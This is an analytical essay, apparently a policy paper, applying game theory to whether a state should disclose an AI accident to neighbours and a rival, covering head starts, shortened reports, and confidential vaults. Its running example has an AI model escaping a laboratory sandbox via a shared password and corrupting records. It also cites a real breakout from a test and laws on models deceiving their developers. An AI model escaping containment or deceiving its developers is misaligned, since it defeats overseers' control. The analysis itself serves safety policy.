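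The state must also be tempted to exaggerate the danger to one audience and play it down to the other. That is plausible if it gains from its neighbours' caution, as when it wants them to adopt stricter rules on AI. But after an embarrassing accident, a state may fear that its neighbours will demand compensation or ban its AI products. It then wants to play the danger down to everyone, so v1 and w1 are both negative and its public statements are uninformative. This situation seems more common, and a listening rival then only gives the state another reason to lie.

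### An experiment with students

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who could report it truthfully or lie. Receivers read the report and then chose an action. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both receivers saw the same report. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

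In the games of one-sided discipline and subversion, the first receiver was in the neighbour's position and the second was in the rival's, because the sender gained whenever the second receiver guessed wrong. In the game of mutual discipline, the sender wanted one receiver to always act as if the coin had landed heads and the other to always act as if it had landed tails.

| Case | Sender honest with each receiver alone | Sender honest in public | First receiver followed the public report | Second receiver followed it |
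|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

Mutual discipline worked almost perfectly. Senders who were unreliable with either receiver alone became honest in front of both, and both receivers believed them. Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons across all five cases. Senders responded to the second audience as the theory predicts in all ten, and receivers did in eight.

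Receivers made their largest error under one-sided discipline, where students in the rival's position should have believed every report but rejected 83% of them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students noticed their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, who was keeping the sender honest.

The result for subversion is more worrying for a state that must warn its neighbours publicly. Senders still told the truth 80% of the time, well above the 50% that the theory predicts, but students in the neighbour's position acted on the report only 22% of the time. Those rates imply that they chose correctly in about a third of rounds, which is worse than random guessing. Neighbours who know that a rival is listening may dismiss a true alarm even when the announcing state is more honest than its interests would lead them to expect.

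Receivers made fewer mistakes in the three-person games as they gained experience. Governments facing their first serious AI accident would have had no such practice.

### Why the state may still prefer to say nothing

Even where honest talk is possible, it may not happen. Every game of this kind also has a pooling equilibrium, in which the audiences ignore the message and the sender therefore has no reason to make it informative. Whether the announcing state would prefer that outcome depends on what its audiences do when they learn nothing.

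Suppose precautions reduce the neighbour's payoff by 1 but spare it a loss of 10 if the hazard is spreading. The neighbour will take precautions if it thinks the chance of a spreading hazard is above 1/10. As in the base case, the rival attacks if it thinks that chance is above 1/4.

If the chance that the hazard is spreading is 5%, an uninformed neighbour carries on and an uninformed rival holds back. Both act as if the fault were contained, which makes the game what Farrell and Gibbons call *coherent*. The state can then get the same result as silence by saying that the fault is contained. If its statements are believed, it can also raise the alarm, and it does so when the hazard is spreading. With the first or third set of figures, it then gets 1 by raising the alarm and 0 by staying quiet.

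Farrell and Gibbons add that silence would be unlikely to last in a coherent game, because the sender could point out that it has a reason to convince its audience only if its statement is true. They expect the sender to speak, and to choose a setting in which its audiences will believe it.

If the chance is 20%, the neighbour takes precautions but the rival still holds back. Farrell and Gibbons call this game *incoherent*, because one audience acts as if the hazard were spreading and the other as if it were contained. Both are acting rationally, because each kind of mistake harms them to different degrees. This split is often the best outcome available to the announcing state.

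| | Silence | Honesty, one-sided discipline | Honesty, mutual discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard spreading (20%) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fault contained (80%) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1 |

Compared with silence, honesty changes two things. If the hazard is spreading, the rival now exploits it, which adds w1 to the state's result. If the fault is contained, the neighbour now carries on as usual, which adds v2. In advance, before it knows what has happened, the state therefore prefers silence if

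πw1 + (1 − π)v2 < 0.

For one-sided discipline, the sum is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so the state slightly prefers honesty. If it cared half as much about needless shutdowns (v2 = 0.5), it would prefer silence. For mutual discipline, the sum is −1.4. Because w1 and v2 are both negative, the sum would be negative at any probability, and the state prefers silence whatever has happened.

A listening rival makes a warning more believable only when the state is tempted to exaggerate to its neighbours. If the neighbours are already cautious and the rival is already holding back, the state has what it wants without speaking, which badly weakens the case for expecting a rival to help. Farrell and Gibbons compare a sender in this position to a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates who will each stay only while they have a chance of getting it. The boss keeps both by revealing nothing.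 Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to avoid public statements, though it may still make meaningless ones in private.

The objection depends on neighbours already taking the precautions the warning would recommend. They may well keep backups and limit network access anyway, but nobody switches off a file-transfer program without some reason to suspect it. The incoherent case is therefore a much stronger reason to expect silence about general dangers than about a particular flaw.

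### Degrees of danger and mixtures of channels

With only two possible facts, a sender reveals either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) replaces the two facts with a scale of severity from 0 to 1, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each audience picks a response on that scale. An audience's *bias* is how much stronger a response it wants than the sender does.

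In private, the sender talks to each audience as if the other did not exist. In public, if it cares equally about both responses, it talks as if it faced a single audience whose bias is the average of the two. As before, messages convey no information once the relevant bias reaches 0.25 in either direction.

| Neighbour's bias | Rival's bias | Average | Private messages | Public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
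| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Neighbour learns everything, rival nothing | Neither learns anything |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Neither learns anything | Both learn everything |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Neighbour learns everything, rival nothing | Both learn whether severity is above 0.75 |

The second row is mutual discipline again. If the state overstated the severity by d, one audience's response would move closer to what the state wants and the other's would move further away. In the example, the state's loss from each response is the square of its distance from the ideal, so the total is

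(d − 0.5)² + (d + 0.5)² = 0.5 + 2d²,

which is smallest when d is 0. The state can do no better than tell the exact truth. Public messages work best when the audiences pull in opposite directions by similar amounts, and private messages work best when only one of them is extreme.

Combining public and private messages can work better than using either alone. In the third row, the state's average loss is 0.146 with private messages and 0.135 with a public one. Goltsman and Pavlov find a combination that lowers it to 0.129. The state first announces publicly whether the severity is above about 0.73. If it is, the state tells the neighbour the exact figure in private; otherwise it says nothing more.

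Because the announcement is public, the state cannot call the danger high to one audience and low to the other. The silence after a "low" announcement also matters, even though the neighbour and the state want the same thing. If the neighbour always learned the exact figure in private, the announcement would affect only the rival, and the rival would not believe it.

This resembles a plausible plan for AI accidents, in which a state raises a public alarm when an accident is severe but gives the details only to its neighbours. But the improvement over a public message is only about 4%, even assuming that private messages stay private. Goltsman and Pavlov also assume that the sender wants both audiences to respond more strongly to greater severity. That could be true if the rival responds by strengthening its own defences, but not if the state wants its rival to do nothing, however severe the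 accident.

Researchers disagree about how much speaking publicly can damage communication. *Going Public* (2026) studies a principal who puts a proposal to a group, and proves that public messages can achieve any outcome that private ones can. That result concerns collective decisions, whereas neighbours and a rival choose their actions separately. Goltsman and Pavlov note that neither their model nor Farrell and Gibbons's allows *mutual subversion*, in which a speaker can communicate honestly to some extent with each audience in private but not at all in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that mutual subversion becomes possible with three facts instead of two.

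McLean's example is a fundraiser facing two sponsors with opposed politics. An AI version could add a third kind of accident, in which the state loses control of a cyberweapon it had promised its neighbours not to build, and the weapon strikes the rival. The state would want the rival to know the strike was accidental, so that the rival does not retaliate, but it would want to hide the strike from its neighbours.

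| What happened | State's gain if the neighbour knows | State's gain if the rival knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading hazard | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Contained fault | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forbidden weapon strikes the rival | −5 | 3 | −2 |

In private, the state could honestly tell its neighbour whether there was a spreading hazard and the rival whether the weapon had escaped. In public it would admit to neither, because both totals are negative. It might still be able to confirm a contained fault, depending on how each audience reacts when a statement leaves the other two possibilities open. McLean identifies reactions that rule this out as well, in which case the audiences learn nothing from public statements.

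The rival's effect can also be milder when there are three possible facts instead of two. Farrell and Gibbons point out that a sender may then reveal one fact in public while leaving the other two indistinguishable. With the rival listening, the warning is vaguer but still useful, and the difference between discipline and subversion becomes one of degree.

### Paying to be believed

A state that cannot convince others with words alone may have to show evidence. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), in *Innovation and Communication*, describe the commercial version of this problem. A firm that needs to sell shares to pay for research cannot show investors how promising the research is without also showing its competitors, but if it doesn't show them, it must sell the shares for less than they are worth. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), the full paper, analyses equilibria in which the only signals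 available to the firm also give competitors directly useful information. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, explain that the firm publishes part of what it knows. This lets it raise money more cheaply but makes its competitors more likely to succeed.

An invented example shows how such a sacrifice can convince investors. Suppose a firm must raise 3 by selling shares. It is worth 12 if its research is strong and 4 if it is weak. Publishing part of the research would reduce the strong firm's value to 11, but it would reduce the weak firm's value to 1 because the weak firm has little else.

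| | Owners' share if the firm publishes | Owners' share if it does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firm | 8/11 of 11 = 8 | 1/4 of 12 = 3 | Publish |
| Weak firm | 8/11 of 1 ≈ 0.7 | 1/4 of 4 = 1 | Keep quiet |

Investors value the firm at 11 if it publishes and at 4 if it doesn't, so they accept a 3/11 share for their money in the first case but demand 3/4 in the second. The weak firm could publish too, but its owners would end up with less than if it hadn't, so investors are right to treat publication as evidence of strength.

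After an AI accident, the part of a report that convinces neighbours may also be the part that helps the rival. To persuade them that its model could escape from other laboratories' sandboxes, a state can publish the method the model used, which a state that was exaggerating would not have. This is a difficulty for proposals to publish only the protective content, because a report without the strategic content may be safe for the state but unconvincing to everyone else.

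However, a painful disclosure is convincing only if it would hurt an exaggerating state more than an honest one, or if it is impossible to fake. If the announcing state revealed that its sandbox shared a password with other servers, it would suffer equally whether the hazard was spreading or contained, so neighbours could not infer from the revelation which was true.

In Anton and Yao's model, an inventor without legal protection reveals part of an idea to two buyers, who then bid for the rest. The inventor can also put up a bond, which is money the inventor would lose if the idea failed. A larger bond lets the inventor prove the idea's value while revealing less of it. A state could similarly promise to compensate its neighbours if a warning proved false, and might then need to publish fewer details. Farrell and Gibbons exclude such side payments. They also leave out reputation, which would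 give a state that expects to issue more warnings another reason to be truthful.

Even a state that could convince its neighbours may decide not to. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) study a firm whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor, and whose profits depend on how the competitor reacts to it. They find that the reasonable equilibria maximise the firm's average profits before financing costs, and that these often all involve pooling, in which firms with good and bad prospects choose the same contract, so it reveals nothing to investors or the competitor.

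### Warnings with and without technical detail

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the rival learns what is true but gains no new abilities. A rival that hears a hazard is spreading learns when to attack, but not how. The model therefore fits a warning without details much better than a report that names the flaw.

Suppose that, in the first of the three accidents, the neighbour can protect itself only if the state publishes details that let the rival do 2 extra units of damage. The state's payoff from honestly reporting a spreading hazard is now 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it gets from a false all-clear. The case has changed from one-sided discipline to subversion, although neither audience's interests have changed.

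Details also make a warning easier to believe without the rival's help. In the third accident, neighbours distrust a private alarm because the state would raise it even if the fault were contained. If they could test the alarm on their own machines, they would not need a listening rival to discourage the state from raising false alarms. The rival adds most to the credibility of claims that neighbours cannot test, such as whether copies of the model are still running outside the laboratory.

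## The case for telling neighbours and the rival different things

In the base case, the announcing state chooses between a full public report and silence. It stays silent because a full report would gain it 3 and lose it 5. People who design reporting systems tend to think the state has more options. It could cut the most dangerous passages, warn its neighbours some weeks before everyone else, or hand the whole file to an organisation that keeps secrets. Each option is meant to reduce the loss from exploitation by more than it reduces the neighbours' protection.

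### Leaving things out

Suppose the laboratory in the invented accident describes the corrupted records and tells everyone to switch off the file-transfer program, but leaves out the shared password and the instructions that led the model to break out. Neighbours can no longer test their own models for the same behaviour, so the warning is worth 8 to them instead of 10. The rival can still attack, but without those details it succeeds only 40% of the time, so the state's expected loss falls from 5 to 2.

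| Response to a revealing accident | Neighbours' gain | State's share of it (30%) | State's loss to the rival | State's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full report | 10 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Shortened report | 8 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The state now announces. The state and its neighbours jointly gain 8 − 2 = 6, more than the 5 they would gain from a full report.

Whether a cut is worth making depends on how much protective and exploitable content it removes. If a report keeps a share f of the protection and a share g of the harm from exploitation, the state's net benefit is 3f − 5g, so it will publish only if g is at most 0.6f. A report that keeps 80% of the protection must therefore remove at least 52% of the harm. The report above removes 60%.

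The rival can also learn something from a report's brevity. After a harmless accident, the state prefers to publish in full, which gains it 3 instead of 2.4, so a short report is a sign that the accident exposed a weakness. The expected loss of 2 already accounts for this, since it is calculated on the assumption that the rival attacks.

The state could do better by using the same short form for every accident. The rival would then put the chance of a weakness at 1/2. It would expect to gain 4 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.8 from an attack that works 40% of the time, which is less than the 1 it would spend, so it would not attack. The state would get 2.4 from every accident, compared with an average of 1.7 when it publishes harmless accidents in full and uses the short form for the others.

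However, the state would be tempted to break its own rule. After each harmless accident it could gain 0.6 by publishing everything, but once it started doing so, short reports would look suspicious again. The state would probably need a law that set in advance what an incident report contains.

### When the facts come apart, and when they don't

All of this assumes that the laboratory can find passages to cut that matter more to the rival than to the neighbours. The treasure game from the opening section has none, because both players want the same fact, so a public announcement can't help the defender. The game with four facts is more hopeful. Mattsson and colleagues describe it abstractly, but it fits an accident if two of the facts concern which program has a flaw and the other two concern which of a laboratory's servers is open to attack. The defender chooses a program to repair while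 the attacker chooses a server to break into. They divide a prize of 1, and in each case only one player's choice matters.

| Fact (25% chance each) | Whose choice matters | Defender's payoff with no advice | With every fact published | With only flaws published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program has a flaw | Defender's | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second program has a flaw | Defender's | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
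| First server is open | Attacker's | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second server is open | Attacker's | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In the last column, the adviser sends the same blank message whichever server is open. The attacker can infer from it that one of them is open, but he still has to guess which, so he wins half the time, as he would with no adviser. The defender, meanwhile, learns everything useful to her.

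Real facts are rarely so simple, and it can be hard to decide what to cut. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding a defender's best public messages is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, which means no known method is quick in every case. Officials with a few hours to edit a report would have to rely on judgement.

Mattsson and colleagues' main theorem is less encouraging. It concerns contests in which each side has a best plan, meaning the mixture of actions that guarantees it the most whatever its opponent does. In a large contest, neither side may be able to work out its plan without help. If an adviser publishes the defender's plan, however, the attacker can work out his own fairly easily. He checks which of his options do best against her plan, then solves a set of simultaneous equations. The theorem states that the following cannot all be true:

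- The adviser always gives the defender enough information to find her best plan.
- In at least one contest, the attacker still cannot find his.
- Both of them can read the same advice.

In one of their examples, a defender divides guards of different strengths between a left-hand site and a right-hand site. The attacker strikes one site with a force half as strong as all the guards combined, and the stronger side wins. The defender wins ties on the right, and a coin toss settles ties on the left. The attacker should strike left two times in three if the guards can be split into two equally strong groups, and half the time if they can't. With many guards, it is very hard to work out whether this is possible. But the defender's best plan uses an even split whenever there is one, so an attacker who reads the plan learns whether there is.

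The theorem weakens the case for careful reporting less than it may seem to, because it covers only public advice that gives the defender complete help in every contest. With such advice, the attacker can always find his best plan too. A shortened report gives less help than that, and the attacker can't read a private one.

The theorem and both games also assume that whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. Mattsson and colleagues chose such zero-sum games because help and harm have exact definitions in them, and they don't claim that most conflicts are zero-sum. The base case isn't, since a full report on a revealing accident leaves the neighbours 10 better off, the state 5 worse off and the rival 3 better off, a combined gain of 8. Some help to the rival may be worth accepting in such a case, whereas in a zero-sum game it would cancel the benefit.

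A shortened report may also fail to persuade anyone. Intelligence agencies have long faced this problem because they often *scrub* findings, removing whatever would reveal their sources, before sharing them. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that scrubbing usually works badly. The missing details are often the ones readers need to act, and readers distrust a bare conclusion from a government with a stake in the matter.

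In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding evidence against itself. Neighbours might have the same doubt about a shortened accident report. They could easily confirm that their own records were corrupted, but they would have to take the state's word that no copy of the model was still running.

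### Telling neighbours first

If the state can't separate what neighbours need to know from what would help the rival, it may still be able to give neighbours a *head start*, a period in which they have the warning and the rival does not. Computer security relies on head starts. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell the company that makes it and wait for a repair before telling the public.

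The wait before publication can be too long as well as too short. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who sets a deadline for publication and a vendor who decides how fast to fix the flaw. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it works too slowly unless the deadline makes it speed up.

In an invented example, attackers cost customers 1 a week while an unrepaired flaw is secret, because some attackers find it on their own, and 16 a week once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. It also spends 16/t to finish a repair in t weeks, since faster work is more expensive. If the flaw stays secret, the vendor minimises 16/t + t/4 and takes 8 weeks. If the coordinator publishes immediately, the vendor minimises 16/t + 4t and takes 2 weeks. If the coordinator sets a deadline of 4 weeks, the vendor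 finishes on the last day, because each further week would cost it 4 in losses and save it at most 1 on the repair.

| Policy | Weeks to repair | Cost of the repair | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Publish after 4 weeks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Publish at once | 2 | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The software industry settled on a 90-day deadline for disclosing security flaws, with a possible extension of 30 days. A state could set a similar deadline after an AI accident by telling its neighbours the date it will publish.

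A head start would also give the laboratory time to repair its own weaknesses. This matters less in ordinary software disclosure, because the researcher who finds a flaw usually isn't the one it exposes. In the base case, the state would publish once the exploitation cost had fallen from 5 to 3. The laboratory can change a password within minutes, but the state must wait for facts that reveal the laboratory's capability to go out of date as the rival catches up.

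According to Landolt and colleagues, a head start depends on three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must finish the repair before attackers discover the flaw, and users must install the repair before attackers can use it to work out an attack. AI threatens all three conditions. The time needed to turn a repair into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

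Landolt and colleagues therefore propose giving defenders better tools first, as well as earlier information. In their model, a laboratory with a new AI model can release it to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or let only defenders use it for a number of weeks. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. An attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an attack. The table gives the researchers' estimates of each step's weekly chance of success with two Anthropic models, the older one first.

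| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Write a repair | 24% | 31% |
| Test the repair | 29% | 37% |

The average wait for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance. If both sides have Opus 4.6, the attacker is ready after about 11.7 weeks and the repair ships after 13.2, counting one week for shipping. If both have Mythos Preview, those times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defenders have Mythos Preview, the repair ships after 10.2 weeks and the attacker, still using Opus 4.6, is ready after 11.7.

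In the full model, attackers can also work backwards from a repair. With two flaws, the recommended head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, it is about 12 weeks. These lengths are uncertain because Landolt and colleagues had to assume a cost of delay, and they got the weekly chances by asking a single language model to play five kinds of security expert. The case for giving some head start is stronger, because doing so was the best policy in at least 80% of their simulations for every pair of successive models they tried.

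The real example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, before its public release. The UK AI Security Institute had found it was the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used it to find and repair 271 flaws before the release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

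Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can use a head start well. It is a weaker precedent for accidents, because Anthropic had a success to announce and plenty of time to choose its partners. A state facing an embarrassing emergency would have neither advantage. Glasswing also left out most of the organisations that an accident might harm, so a state that copied it would protect only some of its neighbours.

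In the invented accident, privately describing the flaw to neighbours might give them only a short head start, because a rival with a similar model could soon find the flaw itself. If the state trusted the neighbours with its model, it could lengthen their head start by letting them use the model to search their own systems.

Leaks limit how many neighbours the state can tell. If a leak would lose it the full 5 and a private warning is worth 3, it should warn as long as the chance of a leak is below 60%. Suppose each government it tells has a 5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The state can then tell up to 17 governments, at which point the chance that at least one leaks is 58%. If it told 40, the chance would be 87%. The real limits are lower, because a warning that reaches only 17 governments would be worth less than 3. The file-transfer program is in use in dozens of countries,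 so the state needs some way to protect many neighbours while trusting few of them.

### A recipient that keeps secrets

Governments have the same problem when they hold secret evidence that another state has broken an international rule. Publishing the evidence would help to stop the violation, but it would also reveal how the government got it, and others would adapt (Carnegie and Carson, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, 2019).

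In 1962, the United States published intelligence about Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a great deal of support. The next year, a memo to the director of the CIA warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against it, but kept the evidence to themselves.

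Governments can share such evidence with close allies, but they often need to persuade other countries instead. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

Their solution is an international organisation that keeps a government's evidence secret but publishes conclusions based on it. The government shows the evidence to a few vetted staff, and the organisation's experts check it against other sources before publishing. The organisation needs secure storage and a reputation for neutrality. Unlike a scrubbed report, its conclusions are credible because somebody without a stake in the matter has seen the details.

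After an AI accident, such a body could inspect the laboratory's logs and tell every neighbour whether copies of the model had escaped. This arrangement resembles Goltsman and Pavlov's combination of a public alarm with private details, except that here the details go to a referee.

There is some evidence that vaults work. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, find that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They compare the periods before and after the change, and argue that the end of the Cold War made the reform possible. The end of the Cold War could also have made states more willing to share intelligence regardless of the reform, so some of the effect may not be due to better secrecy. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, regards shared intelligence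 as critical to verifying arms agreements, though he notes that sharing it creates risks for both the verifying body and the intelligence agencies.

Carnegie and Carson's theory fits AI accidents badly in one important way. In the theory, governments want to report because they are accusing someone else. Carnegie and Carson expect a government to stay silent, with or without a vault, when the information would incriminate it. A state reporting its own AI accident is much closer to this second case, although an accident need not break any rule and the state does gain something from its neighbours' safety.

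The state's decision to report may therefore depend on what the recipient does next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them, because companies that fear a fine won't volunteer information. In the base case, if a confidential report led to compensation claims that cost the state 2, the report would be worth 1 to it instead of 3, and the highest leak risk it would accept would fall from 60% to 20%.

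A vault for AI accidents should probably have no power to punish. The IAEA's three reporting systems for incidents at power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities may be a better precedent than its handling of intelligence, because countries use those systems to report their own failures.

Carnegie and Carson found that leaks from the organisations they studied were rare, and they point out that a vault only has to be safer than publication. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with people who work in such organisations, who may think well of their own security and would not know about an undetected theft. One interviewee expected that a few states known for cyber espionage could get into some of his organisation's systems, but thought the systems were useful because they kept everyone else out. That is reassuring for trade secrets, but an AI power's main rival is likely to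 be one of those few states, so a vault could keep an accident report from almost everybody except the rival it was meant to exclude. This seems to be the proposal's most serious weakness.

### Confidentiality in the incident laws

Existing AI laws create recipients of this kind within countries. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. Article 78(5) matters more to neighbours because it allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains. The EU can in effect use these agreements to choose, before an accident, which neighbours to warn. But the article only permits sharing, and it doesn't cover neighbours without an agreement.

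In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". All three use the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test, arguably fits none of them.

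Some state laws also restrict what agencies may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, since those assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. A warning could reach an agency in Illinois and go no further. This confidentiality reduces the harm the rival could do by exploiting the warning, but it also leaves the neighbours less protected.

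Arnold and Llerena also criticise the laws for requiring little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. They are right that outsiders can learn little from such a report. Outsiders couldn't use it to judge how hard the sandbox was to escape, for example. But if everyone must use a brief form, a rival can't treat brevity as a sign of weakness. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would hinder the emergency response, a developer could first send a simple notice and then provide details once the incident is over. Keeping those details confidential would preserve most of the benefit of a brief form.

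An agency can also act on a report without disclosing its contents. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would investigate and could then order every relevant developer to improve its security. The other developers might never learn which one had failed or how.

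Ortega's proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would miss the unreleased model in the invented accident. It also depends on an authority that can give orders. Carnegie and Carson note that governments are reluctant to let international organisations even collect sensitive information themselves. Governments would presumably be more reluctant to take orders about their laboratories. Neighbouring states would therefore receive advice rather than orders, and have to decide whether to trust it.

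### A rival that knows about the channel

A private warning can backfire even if nobody leaks it. Mattsson and colleagues prove this with a game that translates naturally to an AI accident. A flaw is equally likely to be in either of two programs. A neighbour can repair one of them and reopen its network, or keep it all closed. At the same time, the rival must choose whether to attack by some other route or hold back. Attacking is worthwhile only if the network is open. Each cell gives the neighbour's payoff and then the rival's.

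| | Rival attacks | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour repairs the right program | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Neighbour keeps the network closed | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Neighbour repairs the wrong program | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without a warning, the neighbour would choose the wrong program half the time, so it keeps its network closed. The rival therefore holds back, and the neighbour gets 3. Suppose the announcing state can privately tell the neighbour which program has the flaw. The neighbour then does better to repair the program and reopen, whatever the rival does. The rival hasn't seen the message, but it knows the channel exists, so it expects an open network and attacks, and the neighbour gets 2. If the channel itself were secret, the neighbour would get 4.

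The result depends on the warning making the neighbour a more attractive target, and most repairs make it a less attractive one. The result is a reason for neighbours to be discreet about when they reopen their networks, but hardly a reason to do without private warnings.

A more ordinary danger is that the rival notices how neighbours respond. If hospitals in a dozen countries switch off the same program overnight, the rival can guess there has been an accident. But if a state privately reports every accident, the rival learns little from this, because it still can't tell a revealing accident from a harmless one.

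Regular reporting can also make silence look like a bad sign. In Mattsson and colleagues' game of strong and weak defenders, the attacker took silence as proof of weakness. The researchers note that the defender could avoid this if the adviser committed in advance to saying nothing.

A trusted organisation might create the same trap by certifying periods in which nothing happened. In the base case, the state stays silent about revealing accidents, and the rival can't tell those periods from ones without an accident. If inspectors could certify the periods without accidents, the rival would know that any period with neither a certificate nor a report contained a revealing accident, and it would attack. With a 40% chance of success, the attack would lose the state 2, as much as reporting in full. Over a hundred periods, the state's total would fall from 30 (ten harmless accidents at 3 each)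 to 10. A state that expected this might refuse to let the inspectors in, even if it didn't mind what else they would see.

A shortened report removes the trap. The state gets 0.4 from each revealing accident, so its total is 34 whether or not anyone certifies the quiet months. Certificates only take away the chance to hide, and a state that does better by reporting has no use for that chance. An international agreement that required full reports would therefore have more trouble attracting members than one that accepted short ones.

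## The case for warning the rival as well

A warning that helps the rival prevent an accident can also protect the state that gave it, a benefit the worked example has so far left out. The rival may be building similar systems and testing them in similar sandboxes. If one of its models escaped through the same file-transfer program, it could corrupt records in the announcing state too.

Suppose the rival's laboratory has a 10% chance of an accident that would do the announcing state 25 units of damage, and a warning would prevent it. The warning is then worth a further 2.5 to the state, so b rises from 3 to 5.5. This exceeds the loss of 5 from exploitation, so the state now announces every accident. Its silence therefore reliably means that it has had none, which makes the outcome a separating equilibrium.

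Any averted loss above 2 would have been enough, but the loss must be net of anything the state gains from the rival's accident. A competing state might welcome an accident that stayed inside the rival's laboratory, because it would set the rival back. A state has a much stronger selfish reason to want a careful rival when accidents spread across borders.

The rival's safety can be reason enough to publish a report even when it isn't reason enough to send the rival a separate message. The table compares four choices, using the shortened report from the previous section. That report keeps 80% of the protection and cuts the state's expected loss to 2.

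| Choice | Value of neighbours' safety | Value of averting the rival's accident | Loss to the rival | State's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report to everyone | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Shortened report to everyone | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Full report to neighbours only, with no leaks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shortened report to the rival only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a state could trust its neighbours to keep a warning secret, it would do best to warn only them. With these numbers, the state gains nothing by contacting the rival directly, so doing so is justified only if it brings some other benefit.

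### When an accident looks like an attack

Suppose some of the corrupted records belong to the rival's armed forces. The rival's investigators trace the intrusion to a laboratory in the announcing state, but they cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. If the rival has a 30% chance of retaliating, and retaliation would do 10 units of damage, the expected damage from staying silent is 3 units. In the decision rule, L is 3 and C − L falls to 2. The state should then announce even if it gives no weight to accidents in the rival's laboratory.

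Warning the rival prevents retaliation only if the rival believes the damage was an accident. Once the rival has found the damage, a state that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. An early alert is more convincing because it lets the rival switch off the program and stop the damage. Suppose a deliberate attack gains the attacker 6 if it runs its course, but the attacker then loses 3 to retaliation, for a net gain of 3. If an early alert would avoid the retaliation but cut the gain to 1, an attacker would keep quiet. The rival could therefore infer that a state that gave an early alert had suffered an accident.

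In the hypothetical accident, the laboratory took nine hours to notice the traffic, and the rival might have found the damage first. The state would have to send its alert before it understood the cause. Making alerts routine may also lead the rival to treat any intrusion without an alert as deliberate, including one that the laboratory has not yet noticed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI powers to sabotage each other's most threatening projects, often covertly. They point out that training runs can go wrong for many reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. A government that expects sabotage could therefore easily mistake an ordinary failure for it. If the announcing state says the accident was its own fault, it also tells the rival that it is not looking for someone to blame.

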